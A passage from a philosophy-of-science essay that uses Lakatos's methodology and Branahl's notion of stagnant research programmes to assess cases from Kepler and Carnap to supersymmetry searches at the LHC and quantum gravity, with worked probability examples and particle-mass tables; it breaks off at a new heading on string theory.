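Even if the decline is real and large, we could infer little from it about whether any particular programme is stagnant, partly because the index and Lakatos's standard measure different things. Branahl reasons that consolidating papers affirm what scientists already accept, so they produce no progressive problemshift, and that programmes will hover between progress and degeneration if such papers come to predominate. But confirming a novel prediction of an established theory is exactly what Lakatos meant by empirical progress. The detection of gravitational waves in 2015, for example, confirmed a prediction of Einstein's programme. Physicists who cite the detection paper will often cite earlier work on the theory too, and every such citation lowers the paper's disruptiveness. A programme's novel predictions could therefore be confirmed one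 after another while nearly all its papers counted as consolidating.

An average also doesn't show the state of the individual fields or programmes within it. The 2023 study also reported that the number of highly disruptive papers stayed roughly constant from year to year while the total number of papers grew enormously, so the average can fall because there is more ordinary work, without any programme stopping. The average would also be misleading about some young or fast-moving fields, including artificial intelligence and fetal surgery, because Park and colleagues mention studies that found rising disruptiveness there.

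A general slowdown might still matter indirectly. If many programmes stalled at about the same time, one would suspect a common cause and be slower to blame the theorists in any one of them. That cause could be a benign limit, but it could also be rising costs, which Branahl would count as an outside obstacle, or the habits of reading and publishing that Chu and Evans describe, which are the scientists' own doing. One cannot tell from the citation statistics which of these is responsible.

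Branahl says that the disruptiveness study gives at most some indication of universal stagnation. In a footnote, he calls the whole discussion highly speculative, partly because artificial intelligence might set off a scientific revolution within a few years. His case does not depend on these studies, since a category can be useful even if few programmes belong to it. Citation counts and productivity figures don't show how many do. Finding out would require sampling programmes, listing the novel predictions of each, and checking whether anyone could have tested the unconfirmed ones.

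## Telling an outside obstacle from an internal failure

To use Branahl's third category, someone has to find out why a programme has had no success. A programme held back by an outside obstacle can look much like one with an internal fault, since both have theorists at work and no new confirmed facts. Anyone who confuses the two may keep a faulty programme going by calling it stagnant, or condemn a sound one.

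### Three kinds of standstill

Branahl thinks that a programme without progressive rivals can come to a standstill in three ways.

A research programme's field may be exhausted. He compares this with a search for new continents, which must fail because sailors have already found them all. He classifies such programmes inconsistently. He first says that such a programme is not even degenerating, because it no longer exists, but later lists it under malign stagnation, which he equates with degeneration. He also grants that exhaustion is not always obvious at once. People have announced it too early, as when the physicist Philipp von Jolly advised the young Max Planck against theoretical physics in the 1870s, telling him that almost nothing was left to discover.

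The problem may instead be ill-posed because a false assumption in the hard core makes something ordinary look like an anomaly. No amount of work will then explain it. This can happen even when a programme has no rivals, because perhaps nobody has thought of better assumptions yet.

A programme is stagnant only when a benign epistemic limit prevents tests of a well-posed problem. Branahl adds that such a programme's approach is correct, but this does not follow, because a theory that nobody can test may still be false. He partly concedes this in a footnote, where he allows that several programmes may stagnate at the same time although only one of them can have a sound hard core. If two programmes give incompatible answers to the same question, and the same obstacle prevents tests of both, at least one of them also has a fault.

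Finding an obstacle therefore explains why evidence is missing, but doesn't clear the programme of faults. An inspector has to look for those separately.

### Problems with nothing to explain

Branahl describes two kinds of pseudo-problem. A misplaced problem is a real one that people are trying to solve in the wrong programme. Explaining the specific heats of gases, which required quantum theory, is close to an example. An ill-defined problem arises when observations conflict only with an assumption that no observation supports, such as the belief that certain numbers in nature must form a pattern. No programme could solve it, because there is nothing to explain.

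His example of an ill-defined problem is Johannes Kepler's attempt to explain how far the planets are from the sun. In 1596 astronomers knew of six planets, with five gaps between them. There are exactly five Platonic solids, the shapes whose faces are all the same regular polygon. Kepler put one solid in each gap, with the cube between Saturn and Jupiter and the tetrahedron, a pyramid of four triangles, between Jupiter and Mars. The solids then determine the planets' relative distances. The sphere through the corners of a cube is √3, or about 1.73, times as wide as the largest sphere that fits inside it, and Saturn is on average about 1.83 times as far from the sun as Jupiter. For a tetrahedron the ratio is 3, and Jupiter is on average about 3.4 times as far from the sun as Mars. Kepler improved the fit by giving the planets' spheres some thickness, to allow for each planet's changing distance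 from the sun.

According to Branahl, the distances are accidents of how the solar system formed, and planets circle billions of other stars at other distances. Kepler could not have known this. His answer was open to refutation, since Herschel's discovery of Uranus in 1781 created a sixth gap and there is no sixth solid. But refuting an answer doesn't show that the question was empty. By 1781 astronomers had another pattern, the Titius–Bode rule, which gives the distances, in multiples of the earth's, as

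0.4 + 0.3 × 2ⁿ

The Titius–Bode rule put the next planet beyond Saturn at 19.6 astronomical units from the sun, and Uranus was found at 19.2. This looked like a confirmed novel prediction until 1846, when Neptune was found at 30.1 instead of the predicted 38.8. So people working on an ill-defined problem can seem to be making progress for decades. Their work may also lead to something better. Kepler's interest in the planets' distances eventually led him to his third law, which relates a planet's distance from the sun to its orbital period and which astronomers still use.

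The definition of an ill-defined problem is very hard to apply, because nobody can survey all imaginable programmes. Branahl recommends that scientists and philosophers make the diagnosis together, but philosophers may not agree either. He lists research on consciousness as another candidate for stagnation, quoting the philosopher David Chalmers, who wrote that we are "entirely in the dark" about how consciousness fits into nature. But he notes that for Daniel Dennett, who denied that experience has the private felt qualities most philosophers ascribe to it, explaining those qualities would be an ill-defined problem. If Chalmers is right, this research may be stagnant, and if Dennett is right, part of it is degenerating. Nobody could tell which of them is right by looking at the research record.

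### When missing evidence counts against a programme

In 2009 the philosopher Elliott Sober examined the slogan that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. His main example is the search for fossils of forms intermediate between two species. Such forms must once have lived if the species have a common ancestor, and are less likely to have lived if they do not. Finding one therefore supports common ancestry, so by the rules of probability a search that finds none must count against it, though perhaps only very slightly.

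Some invented numbers show how little a failed search for intermediate fossils counts against common ancestry. Suppose that intermediate forms certainly existed if the species share an ancestor and had a 50 per cent chance of existing if they don't, and that searchers had a 1 per cent chance of finding a fossil of a form that did exist. A find is then twice as probable under common ancestry. But the chance of finding nothing is 99 per cent under common ancestry and 99.5 per cent otherwise, so a failed search is almost no evidence either way. If nobody has searched, the lack of fossils is no evidence at all. Sober similarly points out that a net with wide holes will catch only large fish whatever is in the lake, so the catch is no evidence that the lake has no small ones.

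Matthew Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, criticises the view that missing evidence counts only when scientists strongly expected to find some. Scientists who study the distant past seldom have such expectations, yet they still argue from missing evidence. Brewer thinks they are justified because the missing evidence gives them a framework for investigating the auxiliary hypotheses connected with their theory. His objection does not affect the comparison of probabilities, in which missing evidence counts a little even if nobody much expected to find it. But his proposal suits a stalled programme well, since the obvious auxiliary hypothesis to investigate is that the instruments used could have detected the predicted effect.

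The same comparison applies to whole programmes. In the simple model of a deadline, the probability that a programme is sound fell after failed tests but not during years without a test. The illustration below, again with invented numbers, adds two harder cases, one in which nobody knows whether tests were possible and one in which theorists changed their predictions so that they could not be tested. The programme starts with a 50 per cent probability of being sound. A sound programme has a 20 per cent chance of a success in each decade in which tests are possible, and an unsound one never succeeds.

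| What an observer sees | Chance of this if the programme is sound | Chance if it is unsound | Probability that it is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five decades of tests without a success | 33% | 100% | 25% |
| Five decades in which no test was possible | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Five decades without a success, with an even chance that tests were possible | 66% | 100% | 40% |
| Theorists move the predictions beyond the reach of any test | 30% | 60% | 33% |

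In the last row, unsound programmes are assumed to retreat in this way twice as often as sound ones. Only the ratio matters, so rates of 10 and 20 per cent would give the same result. The retreat itself is evidence that the programme is unsound, but the untested years after it don't change the probability further. If a programme has five decades of tests without a success and then retreats, the probability that it is sound falls to about 14 per cent.

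Sound programmes sometimes retreat for good reasons, because a theory may leave the size of an effect open and the first experiments look for the sizes that are easiest to detect. Nobody has measured how often this happens. If sound programmes retreated as often as unsound ones, a retreat would be no evidence against a programme. But a programme whose predictions were always out of reach has not retreated, and it is unfair to treat it as if it had. Distinguishing the two cases requires comparing what theorists predict now with what they predicted earlier.

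### Changes made only to save a theory

That comparison may also reveal changes that are ad hoc, meaning that theorists made them only to get rid of a difficulty. Lakatos distinguished three senses of the term. A change to a theory may be:

- empty, because it adds no new predictions;
- unconfirmed, because it adds predictions but nobody has confirmed any of them;
- a patch, because it has neither of these defects but does not follow from the programme's positive heuristic.

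Lakatos takes one example of an empty change from his work on mathematics, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. Leonhard Euler had proposed that if a solid with flat faces has *V* corners, *E* edges and *F* faces, then

*V* − *E* + *F* = 2

For a cube, the number of vertices minus edges plus faces is 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but for a solid shaped like a square picture frame it is 16 − 32 + 16 = 0. One can save the formula by declaring that a picture frame is not a proper solid, which Lakatos called monster-barring. This removes the counterexample, but the formula now covers fewer shapes and nobody has learnt anything new about them.

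Lakatos's example of an unconfirmed change is Lorentz's hypothesis that bodies contract as they move through the ether. His example of a patch is the formula for heat radiation that Planck published in October 1900. Planck had adjusted an older formula to fit new measurements before he had a theory to explain it.

Someone can detect an empty change by logic alone, and a patch by comparing it with the programme's earlier plans, without an experiment in either case. Knowing that a change is unconfirmed does not help, because any change is unconfirmed if nobody can test it, whether the programme is sound or not. Even a patch is only a warning sign. Planck's formula was a patch, but it was correct, and he began quantum theory by trying to explain it.

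Drawing on the psychologist Paul Meehl, Lakatos thought that patches were especially common in social psychology. In physics, better measurements make it harder for a theory to pass a test, because the theory usually predicts a definite value, but Meehl argued that in psychology they often make it easier. A psychological theory may predict only that two groups will differ, and with enough data researchers will nearly always find some difference. A programme that makes such predictions can collect confirmations whether or not its theories are any good. Readers can see this weakness in the predictions before anyone gathers data.

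### Problems of one's own making

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap tried to use logic to work out how strongly a body of evidence supports a theory. Lakatos called this programme degenerating, although it did not aim to predict facts and so could not degenerate by failing to predict new ones. In *Changes in the problem of inductive logic* (1978, first published 1968), he says that researchers often solve a different problem from the one they began with. He accepts this if the new problem is more interesting, but calls the change a degenerating problemshift if it is less interesting. In extreme cases, researchers solve "no other problems but those which one has oneself created". Researchers in a busy programme tend not to notice the change, so he recommends that they stop occasionally and ask how far they have solved the original problem.

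A standard difficulty in Carnap's system shows what he meant. Suppose that the balls in an urn may be red or white, and that the first *n* balls drawn are all red. On a simple version of Carnap's rules,

P(the next *m* balls are all red) = (*n* + 1) / (*n* + *m* + 1)

After ten red balls, the probability that the next one is red is 11/12, or about 92 per cent. The probability that the next thousand are all red is only about 1 per cent, and for an endless series it is zero. A law of nature covers endlessly many cases, so no amount of evidence could raise its probability above zero. Carnap proposed judging a law by the probability that its next instance will obey it. This removes the difficulty, but it no longer measures how strongly the evidence supports the law itself. The encyclopedia describes a similar shift in the whole programme, which began with the confirmation of scientific theories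 and ended in technical papers about drawing coloured balls from an urn.

A research programme sometimes has to solve problems of its own making before it can solve the original one. Newton's programme, for example, created the problem of how large bodies attract one another, which he had to solve before he could explain the real planets. A programme is at fault when it solves such problems without getting any closer to the original one. People inside and outside the programme may disagree about whether that has happened, and about which problems are interesting.

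Lakatos was hardly a neutral judge in this case. According to the encyclopedia, philosophers generally thought Carnap had won his debate with Popper, because Popper's supposed refutations had all failed. Lakatos accepted that they had failed but used the idea of a degenerating problemshift to argue that Popper had won anyway. *Let's Reappraise Carnapian Inductive Logic!* (Groves 2015) defends Carnap's programme against Lakatos, as does a later article by Groves, *Lakatos's criticism of Carnapian inductive logic was mistaken*.

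### More papers without more knowledge

Javier Anta (2025), in *Intellectual inflation*, describes a form of degeneration that one can partly measure. An area of research is intellectually inflated over a given period if three things are true of it:

- researchers publish significantly more work;
- the content of the work does not improve overall, for instance in accuracy or consistency;
- the work does not add to knowledge overall, for instance through successful predictions or robust explanations.

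Inflation is a matter of degree. Anta says that people who define progress only by content or only by knowledge need just two of the conditions, but people who think both matter need all three.

Anta's main case is the use of information theory in evolutionary biology. In 1948 the engineer Claude Shannon introduced a way to measure information in bits, and in 1961 the geneticist Motoo Kimura used it to describe natural selection as accumulating genetic information. Anta counted 848 publications in this area up to 2023 with at least ten citations. The number published each year rose steeply until 2016 and then fell. He also compared passages from five prominent works and concluded that each began more or less from scratch. By his account, Christoph Adami's description of evolution in 2012 was no more precise than Kimura's half a century earlier. Anta found no successful predictions that depended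 on the idea of information, though he credits the area with useful statistical methods for reconstructing evolutionary trees.

The fall after 2016 is weak evidence, because it may be partly an effect of the counting rule. A paper from 2021 has had much less time to collect ten citations than one from 2001. Anta relies on the fall to argue that the earlier rise was not simply part of the general growth of science.

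Biologists in this area have blamed an outside obstacle for the standstill. Adami wrote in 2024 that it is "not practically feasible" to test whether a trait carries information about every environment to which an organism might be adapted. Anta takes this as a complaint about computing power, which Branahl could accept as a benign limit. Anta replies that computing power has grown exponentially since the late 2000s, while failed predictions in the area have continued to accumulate. This is a good way to test such an excuse, because if an obstacle shrinks for fifteen years and no successes follow, it was probably not the main cause of the standstill.

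One of the failures Anta cites may not be a failure. A formula of Adami's predicted that a certain protein can attach to the DNA of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* at about 700 places, far more than experimenters had found. Adami says that some of the extra places may be real and that a more specific model is needed to tell, so the prediction is unresolved rather than failed.

For comparison, Anta examined a branch of physics that studies systems out of equilibrium using "ensembles", imaginary collections of copies of a system in different states. Its output grew too, with 755 publications between 1938 and 2023. But physicists also made the concept more exact, and from the late 1990s they derived new predictions about very small systems, which experimenters confirmed. So growth in the number of papers is not a bad sign in itself.

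When nobody can test a programme, its lack of new knowledge is no sign of a fault either, so only the condition about content can reveal an internal failure. Theorists who cannot do experiments can still remove contradictions, make vague ideas precise and work out consequences. If they publish more and more over several decades without doing any of this, their inability to experiment does not excuse them. But judging content takes wide reading, and Anta's five short passages are a small sample from 848 publications.

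### Problems that may be too hard for people

The limits of the human mind are the hardest to identify of the obstacles Branahl accepts. He says that experimental limits are often easy to determine, but calls an intellectual limit "speculative". Engineers can calculate how sensitive a detector must be and estimate its cost. To establish an intellectual limit, someone would have to show that a problem has a solution and that people cannot find or understand it. Long failure does not show this, because it would occur whether the problem was ill-posed, very difficult or beyond human understanding. The vortex theorists, for example, blamed the difficulty of the mathematics, but their theory was wrong.

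Two related limits are easier to establish, the first being the amount of calculation a problem needs. There are 4¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰, possible stretches of DNA a hundred letters long, so nobody will ever check them one by one. But somebody may find a method that doesn't require checking them all.

Branahl cites a 2009 paper by the economist Benjamin Jones on the "burden of knowledge". As a science grows, newcomers need longer to learn what others already know, so they have fewer productive years, specialise more narrowly and depend more on teams. Branahl counts this burden as a possible sign of a benign limit if a programme's problems are too large for one person and the need for teamwork holds back new ideas. But scientists can change how they train people and organise teams, and by Branahl's own rule a standstill that people can cure is malign.

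Branahl mentions artificial intelligence as a possible way out of stagnation and cites a system that solved geometry problems from mathematical olympiads. AI has since gone much further. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge used the company's AI, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproven since 1859. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the community around Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, certified the proof as correct.

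Branahl also remarks that people sometimes cannot know how difficult a problem is until they have the solution, which may be unexpectedly simple. With Brownian motion, the kinetic theorists lacked only a short formula specifying what to measure. If the only obstacle anyone can name is the human mind, it is safer to say that nobody knows why the programme has stopped. Branahl's scheme has no category for that answer, because a programme counts as stagnant only if its obstacle is benign, and otherwise as degenerating.

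## Particle physics and quantum gravity as test cases

In Branahl's two main examples, physics beyond the Standard Model and quantum gravity, the obstacle is easier to identify than a limit of the human mind would be. Physicists look for new particles by colliding known ones, and many proposed particles would appear only at energies far beyond the reach of any machine. But theorists in both fields have also made testable predictions, and many of these were wrong.

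### What lies beyond the Standard Model

The Standard Model is a set of equations from the 1970s that describes the 25 known elementary particles and all the forces between them except gravity. Physicists found the last of these particles, the Higgs boson, in 2012 at CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva. The model contains no particle that could make up dark matter, the unseen matter that astronomers infer from its gravity. It also does not explain why neutrinos have mass or why the universe contains more matter than antimatter. Many theorists would also like a grand unified theory, which would show that the three forces the model describes are aspects of a single force. Branahl counts at least a hundred theories since the 1970s that try to fill such gaps, and says that all of them remain unconfirmed.

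Theorists also work on two problems in which no observation contradicts the Standard Model but a number in it seems oddly small. One is the strong CP problem. The theory of the force that binds quarks together contains an angle that could have had any value, but measurements show that it is less than about one ten-billionth. The other is the hierarchy problem, which concerns the mass *m* of the Higgs boson. If unknown heavy particles exist at an energy Λ, they contribute to that mass. Leaving out numerical factors,

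*m*² = *A* + Λ²

where *A* is a number that the theory does not fix and that may be negative. Physicists give masses and energies in GeV, and one GeV is roughly the energy in the mass of a proton. The Higgs boson's mass is 125 GeV, so *m*² is about 16,000. If Λ is 10¹⁵ GeV, then Λ² is 10³⁰, and *A* must cancel it to about 26 decimal places.

Physicists call a theory natural if it needs no such coincidence. Supersymmetry, the idea that every known particle has a heavier partner, would make the Higgs boson's mass natural. The partners' contributions cancel those of the known particles, except for a remainder that depends on the partners' masses, so those masses replace Λ in the formula. If the partners' masses are 1,000 GeV, the two terms need to cancel only to about one part in sixty. Wolchover (2026), in *Is Particle Physics Dead, Dying, or Just Hard?*, recalls that Edward Witten thought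 of this kind of solution in 1981, in which the new particles would be only slightly heavier than the Higgs boson. The LHC should have been able to produce them.

### What the collider has ruled out

Many physicists expected the LHC to find supersymmetry before the Higgs boson, according to Symmetry's *When the universe answers with silence*. They have found no superpartner. The two teams that run the largest detectors both published new limits in 2026. In *Search for supersymmetric particle pair production*, the CMS Collaboration (2026) looked for collisions that produce two electrons or muons and in which some momentum appears to be missing, which an unseen particle could have carried away. The number of such collisions matched the Standard Model's prediction. In *Reinterpretation of searches for supersymmetry in models with variable R-parity-violating coupling strength*, the ATLAS Collaboration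 (2026) reused thirteen earlier searches to cover models in which the lightest superpartner can decay.

| Hypothetical particle | Highest masses excluded | Assumption | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chargino, a charged partner of the force-carrying and Higgs particles | 1,120 GeV | The lightest superpartner is stable | CMS Collaboration |
| Slepton, a partner of the electron or muon | 700 GeV | The lightest superpartner is stable and has no mass | CMS Collaboration |
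| Top squark, a partner of the top quark | 500–540 GeV | It is only about 80 to 173 GeV heavier than a stable lightest superpartner | CMS Collaboration |
| Top squark | 1,000–2,400 GeV | The lightest superpartner can decay; the limit depends on how readily | ATLAS Collaboration |
| Gluino, a partner of the particle that binds quarks | 1,800 GeV | Its decays produce many top quarks | ATLAS Collaboration |

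Limits of this kind usually come from simplified models, in which only a few superpartners are light enough to matter. The choice of model can change the limit considerably, so nobody can name a single mass below which the LHC has ruled out supersymmetry. *Shortcomings of the squark simplified model* (2026) estimates a new limit for squarks in general from older ATLAS data. If the gluino is no more than about three times as heavy as the squarks, collisions should produce more squarks, and the limit rises above 2,400 GeV. This figure is an extrapolation, because ATLAS did not report data for masses that high.

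In the simplest models, the lightest superpartners had to be within the LHC's reach, because heavier ones would not solve the problems that led theorists to propose them. Scientific American's *Supersymmetry Washes Out at the Large Hadron Collider* reports that, over several generations of colliders, theorists tended to raise the predicted masses each time experiments found nothing. By the rough formula above, partners at 2,400 GeV already require a cancellation to about one part in 370. Raising the masses saves supersymmetry from refutation but weakens the main reason for expecting it at these energies.

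Howard Baer, a theorist at the University of Oklahoma, replies in the same article that more sophisticated models are still highly plausible and would leave subtler traces. The search is not finished. The CMS search of November 2026 used data from the LHC's second run, and CMS (2026) says that the third run, which ended on 29 June, delivered far more collisions than ever before. *Searches for strong production of supersymmetric particles with the ATLAS detector* (2026) covers analyses that include only part of the third run. CERN has switched the collider off for an upgrade and plans to restart it in 2030 at up to ten times the collision rate of the original design. The additional collisions will reveal rarer processes, but their energy will hardly change.

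On the evidence so far, low-energy supersymmetry is still degenerating as a solution to the hierarchy problem. Experimenters were able to test it but did not find the expected particles, and theorists revised the predicted masses upwards. Branahl accepts this for the excluded versions, which he calls degenerating branches of a larger programme. Physicists have also shifted their effort. By early 2025 neither detector team had a working group devoted only to supersymmetry, though about a third of the analyses in the new CMS group still concerned it.

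### The desert

There may be no new particles between the LHC's energies and roughly the energy of grand unification, about 10¹⁵ GeV. Physicists call this gap the desert. The unification energy is some seventy billion times the LHC's, which is about 1.4 × 10⁴ GeV. To reach it with magnets like the LHC's, a ring would have to be about two trillion kilometres round, or a fifth of a light year. Branahl thinks that CERN's proposed Future Circular Collider might reach 10⁵ GeV in some forty years, and that a newer technique, which accelerates particles on waves in a plasma, might reach 10⁷ GeV on a very generous estimate.

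CERN reports that in May 2026 its Council named as its preferred next project a collider for electrons and positrons, the electron's antiparticles. The Council hopes to decide by 2028 whether to build it. The collider would reach at most 365 GeV, far short of 10⁵ GeV, according to Physics Today's *If CERN can come up with the requisite billions* (2026), which puts its cost at 15.3 billion Swiss francs and its start at around 2045. CERN cannot pay for it from its own budget. Private donors have pledged a billion dollars, but WinFuture's *Nachfolger des LHC* (2026) reported in October that negotiations over money were still difficult. A proton collider that could reach 10⁵ GeV might follow in the same 91-kilometre tunnel, but Wolchover expects it only by the end of the century, so Branahl's forty years look optimistic.

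Electron collisions are cleaner than proton collisions, so physicists can measure them more exactly and may detect heavy particles indirectly. A new particle of mass *M* typically changes the rates of known processes by a fraction of about

(246 GeV / *M*)²

where 246 GeV is a scale that the Higgs field sets. For a particle of 5,000 GeV the change is about a quarter of one per cent, which a precise machine might detect. For one of 10¹⁵ GeV it is about 6 × 10⁻²⁶, which is hopeless.

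But physicists can test some consequences of unification without a collider. In most grand unified theories protons eventually decay, after an average time that grows with the fourth power of the unification energy. Howard Georgi and Sheldon Glashow proposed the simplest such theory in 1974. In the 1980s experimenters watched large tanks of water for the decays it predicted, saw none and ruled it out. The Super-Kamiokande detector in Japan has since shown that protons last more than 10³⁴ years on average if they decay in the way most common in Georgi and Glashow's theory. Here too, theorists can explain the missing decays by raising the unification energy, because a tenfold increase makes the expected lifetime ten thousand times longer.

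Neutrino masses might even count as a success. In the late 1970s several theorists worked out that if neutrinos have very heavy partners of mass *M*, their own masses should be roughly (246 GeV)²/*M*. An *M* of 10¹⁵ GeV gives about 0.06 electronvolts. Super-Kamiokande showed in 1998 that neutrinos have mass, and at least one kind weighs 0.05 electronvolts or more. The agreement is encouraging, but theorists could choose both *M* and the strength of the coupling, so they could have accommodated a mass a thousand times larger or smaller.

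Branahl's strongest example of stagnation is the search for particles that only a collider near the unification energy could produce. Theorists have worked on these particles for about half a century without a confirmed discovery, so the work meets the criterion of pure theorizing. On the criterion of singularity, Branahl points out that the Standard Model and its mathematics still seem to be the only basis for going further. The benign limit is as clear as such limits get, because physicists can calculate how much more energy a collider would need.

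Branahl thinks the criterion of scientific value is unquestionably met, given the money and the thousands of physicists involved. That is now less certain. Adam Falkowski, a theorist in Paris, told Wolchover that experimental particle physics is dying and that talented young researchers are leaving. Cari Cesarotti, a young theorist at CERN, replied in effect that the field is shrinking partly because people keep calling it dead. If she is right, a false diagnosis could cause the loss of interest that would make the programme degenerating by Branahl's fourth criterion.

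Branahl excludes several problems from this verdict. The strong CP and hierarchy problems may be ill-defined, because the small numbers involved may have no explanation. Dark matter may be a misplaced problem if astronomers' observations require a different theory of gravity rather than a new particle. These questions are undecided, and a larger collider might not settle them, since finding no new particle would not show whether the Higgs boson's mass needs an explanation.

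### Two approaches to quantum gravity

General relativity treats gravity as the curvature of space and time, and the Standard Model treats the other forces by quantum theory. Both work extremely well wherever physicists can test them, but they are inconsistent with each other, and nobody can calculate what happens where both matter, as in the first moments after the Big Bang. Quantum effects of gravity should become strong at the Planck energy,

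*E*ₚ = √(*ħc*⁵/*G*) ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ GeV

Here *ħ* is Planck's constant divided by 2π, *c* is the speed of light and *G* is Newton's constant of gravitation. A ring with the LHC's magnets would need a circumference of about 2,500 light years to reach the Planck energy.

String theory is the more popular approach. Johansson and Matsubara (2009), in *String Theory and General Methodology*, trace it to a theory of about 1970 that was supposed to describe the strong force. Its equations contained a particle of the right kind to carry gravity, and theorists later reinterpreted the theory as one of all the forces. It describes different particles as different vibrations of tiny strings. The strings need ten dimensions, so theorists suppose that six are curled up too tightly to notice. For years they hoped to derive the constants of nature from the theory, but they found perhaps 10⁵⁰⁰ solutions, each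 with different constants.

Loop quantum gravity, which Abhay Ashtekar, Carlo Rovelli and Lee Smolin developed from the later 1980s, has a narrower aim. *Introduction to Loop Quantum Gravity* (2023), a set of notes on Rovelli's lectures, stresses that the goal is to describe the quantum behaviour of gravity and not to explain everything. Space in this theory consists of smallest units, so an area can take only certain values. The smallest above zero is

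4√3 π*γℓ*²

where *ℓ* is the Planck length, about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres, and *γ* is a number that the theory leaves open. Nobody can measure anything so small. The notes concede that the theory has no solid empirical support yet, and record Rovelli's hope of seeing some tests before he dies.

Whether two such rivals satisfy the criterion of singularity depends on how one reads it. If it excludes only programmes with a progressive rival, both satisfy it, because neither has confirmed a novel prediction. But Branahl also describes the criterion as the absence of any alternative, and on that reading each approach disqualifies the other. He avoids the difficulty by treating quantum gravity as a single programme, but this does not fit Lakatos's definition well, because string theorists and loop theorists work on the same problem without sharing a hard core.

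String theory and loop quantum gravity may not be rivals. Cartwright and Frigg, in *String theory under scrutiny*, call string theory the only current contender for a unified theory of physics, since loop theorists do not try to unify the forces. Johansson and Matsubara still count loop quantum gravity as a competitor, because both approaches are meant to give a quantum theory of gravity. The weaker reading of the criterion is more sensible, since it would be odd to call loop quantum gravity degenerating merely because another untested theory exists.

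### Tests that need no giant accelerator

Branahl says that there are no widely accepted ideas even for experiments on quantum gravity. This overstates the obstacle. Some theorists have supposed that space has a fine structure that slightly slows light of high energy, which would break Lorentz invariance, the principle that the laws of physics are the same for all steadily moving observers. Over a distance *D*, light of energy *E* would then arrive late by roughly

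(*E* / *E*ₚ) × (*D* / *c*)

The first factor is tiny, but the second can be billions of years. For light of 31 GeV from seven billion light years away, the delay is about half a second. In 2009 NASA's Fermi telescope recorded light of that energy from a short burst at about that distance. It arrived within a second of the start of the burst, and this and later observations left almost no room for such a delay. Rovelli (2021), in *Considerations on Quantum Gravity Phenomenology*, concludes that theories which break Lorentz invariance may still be possible but that far fewer people now bet on them. (He does not mention that two loop theorists, Rodolfo Gambini and Jorge Pullin, had predicted a related effect in 1999.)

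Rovelli has more hope for an experiment that might fit on a laboratory table, which two groups of physicists proposed in 2017. An experimenter puts each of two small particles into a superposition, a quantum state in which it is in two places at once. This gives four combinations of places, and in one of them the particles are very close together. If each has mass *m* and they stay a distance *d* apart for a time *t*, their gravity shifts the phase of that combination by

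*Gm*²*t* / (*ħd*)

The shift entangles the particles, so neither has a quantum state of its own, and the experimenter can check for this entanglement. The proposal rests on a theorem that two quantum systems cannot become entangled through a third that obeys only classical physics. Entanglement would therefore show that the gravitational field is not classical.

Rovelli thought in 2021 that the necessary technology was not far off, whereas Branahl writes that the masses required make such entanglement impossible in a laboratory. According to the formula, particles of 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ kilograms, a fifth of a millimetre apart for two and a half seconds, would give a shift of about π, which is ample. In 2025 physicists in Vienna showed quantum interference with clusters of thousands of sodium atoms, but each cluster weighed only about 3 × 10⁻²² kilograms, which is tens of millions of times too light.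 Rovelli was therefore optimistic, but Branahl's "impossible" is too strong, because the obstacle is one of engineering and experimenters are making progress on it.

Physicists also disagree about what a positive result would mean. In 2025 Joseph Aziz and Richard Howl argued in *Nature* that classical gravity can produce some entanglement if one describes matter by quantum field theory, though the effect should vary with experimental conditions differently than it would if gravity were quantum. Other physicists soon disputed this.

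Even an undisputed success would not favour string theory over loop quantum gravity, because, as Rovelli points out, all current theories of quantum gravity predict the same result. Whether they would earn any credit depends on what counts as a novel fact. For Zahar, a fact is novel if theorists did not use it to build the theory, so both approaches would have their first empirical success. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also requires that no rival predicts the fact, so neither would earn credit if the two are rivals. But if quantum gravity is one programme, as Branahl assumes, and its rival is the view that gravity is classical, a successful experiment would make it progressive by either definition.

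### Hossenfelder and Rovelli on what went wrong

The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder, who wrote the Nautilus essay that blames wrong predictions for the standstill, rejects the idea that physicists have just been unlucky. She says they have plenty of data and that existing theories explain all of it well. She estimates that theorists made tens of thousands of predictions for the LHC, all of them wrong. The number of physicists grew about a hundredfold during the twentieth century, so by her calculation they now work as many hours in 14 months as they did in 40 years a century earlier. She admits that progress does not scale so simply, but thinks the comparison undermines the excuse that long waits are normal.

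She blames theorists' habit of trying to solve problems that do not exist, such as the supposed ugliness of a theory. Nautilus' *Why Beauty Is Fatal to Physics* adds that experiments testing badly motivated hypotheses are likely to find nothing new. She wants theorists to work instead on mathematically well-defined problems, such as the inconsistency between particle physics and gravity.

Her count of failures is weaker evidence against the method than it seems, because many of the proposed theories contradict one another, so nearly all of them had to be wrong even if the method was sound. Thousands of wrong guesses are a bad sign only if physicists had a good reason to expect one of them to be right. She has a strong case on this point, because naturalness was supposed to provide that reason and led many theorists to expect new particles at the LHC. But her diagnosis applies mainly to predictions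 for energies that physicists could reach. Branahl objects that she ignores the possibility that somebody has already found the right theory but nobody can test it.

Rovelli's diagnosis is partly similar, though he sees no general crisis. In Scientific American's *The Philosophy of Guessing Has Harmed Physics, Expert Says*, he blames the belief that physicists can make progress by guessing new theories while ignoring the lessons of earlier ones. In his 2021 paper, he says that failed predictions seldom rule out a theory but do lower our confidence in it, and he counts the failure to find superpartners as strong evidence against string theory. He calls the result "a victory" for programmes that never relied on low-energy supersymmetry.

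Rovelli, who helped to found loop quantum gravity, puts too much weight on the LHC's failure to find supersymmetry. Supersymmetry belongs to the hard core of string theory in Johansson and Matsubara's reconstruction, but string theorists need it only at some energy, which may be far above the LHC's. Its absence at low energies counts against string theory only to the extent that string theory made it likely to appear there. The failure to find it also does not confirm a novel fact predicted by loop quantum gravity.

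Rovelli makes a similar argument about the cosmological constant, a number in Einstein's equations that affects how fast the universe expands. Astronomers have found that it is positive, while most work in what he describes as a large research community assumes that it is negative. String theorists can reply that they often assume a negative value because it makes the mathematics easier, just as Newton began with a single planet. That reply is good if they have a plan for getting from there to a positive value. They have proposed solutions with a positive constant since 2003, but they still disagree about whether these work.

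### String theory by Lakatos's standard

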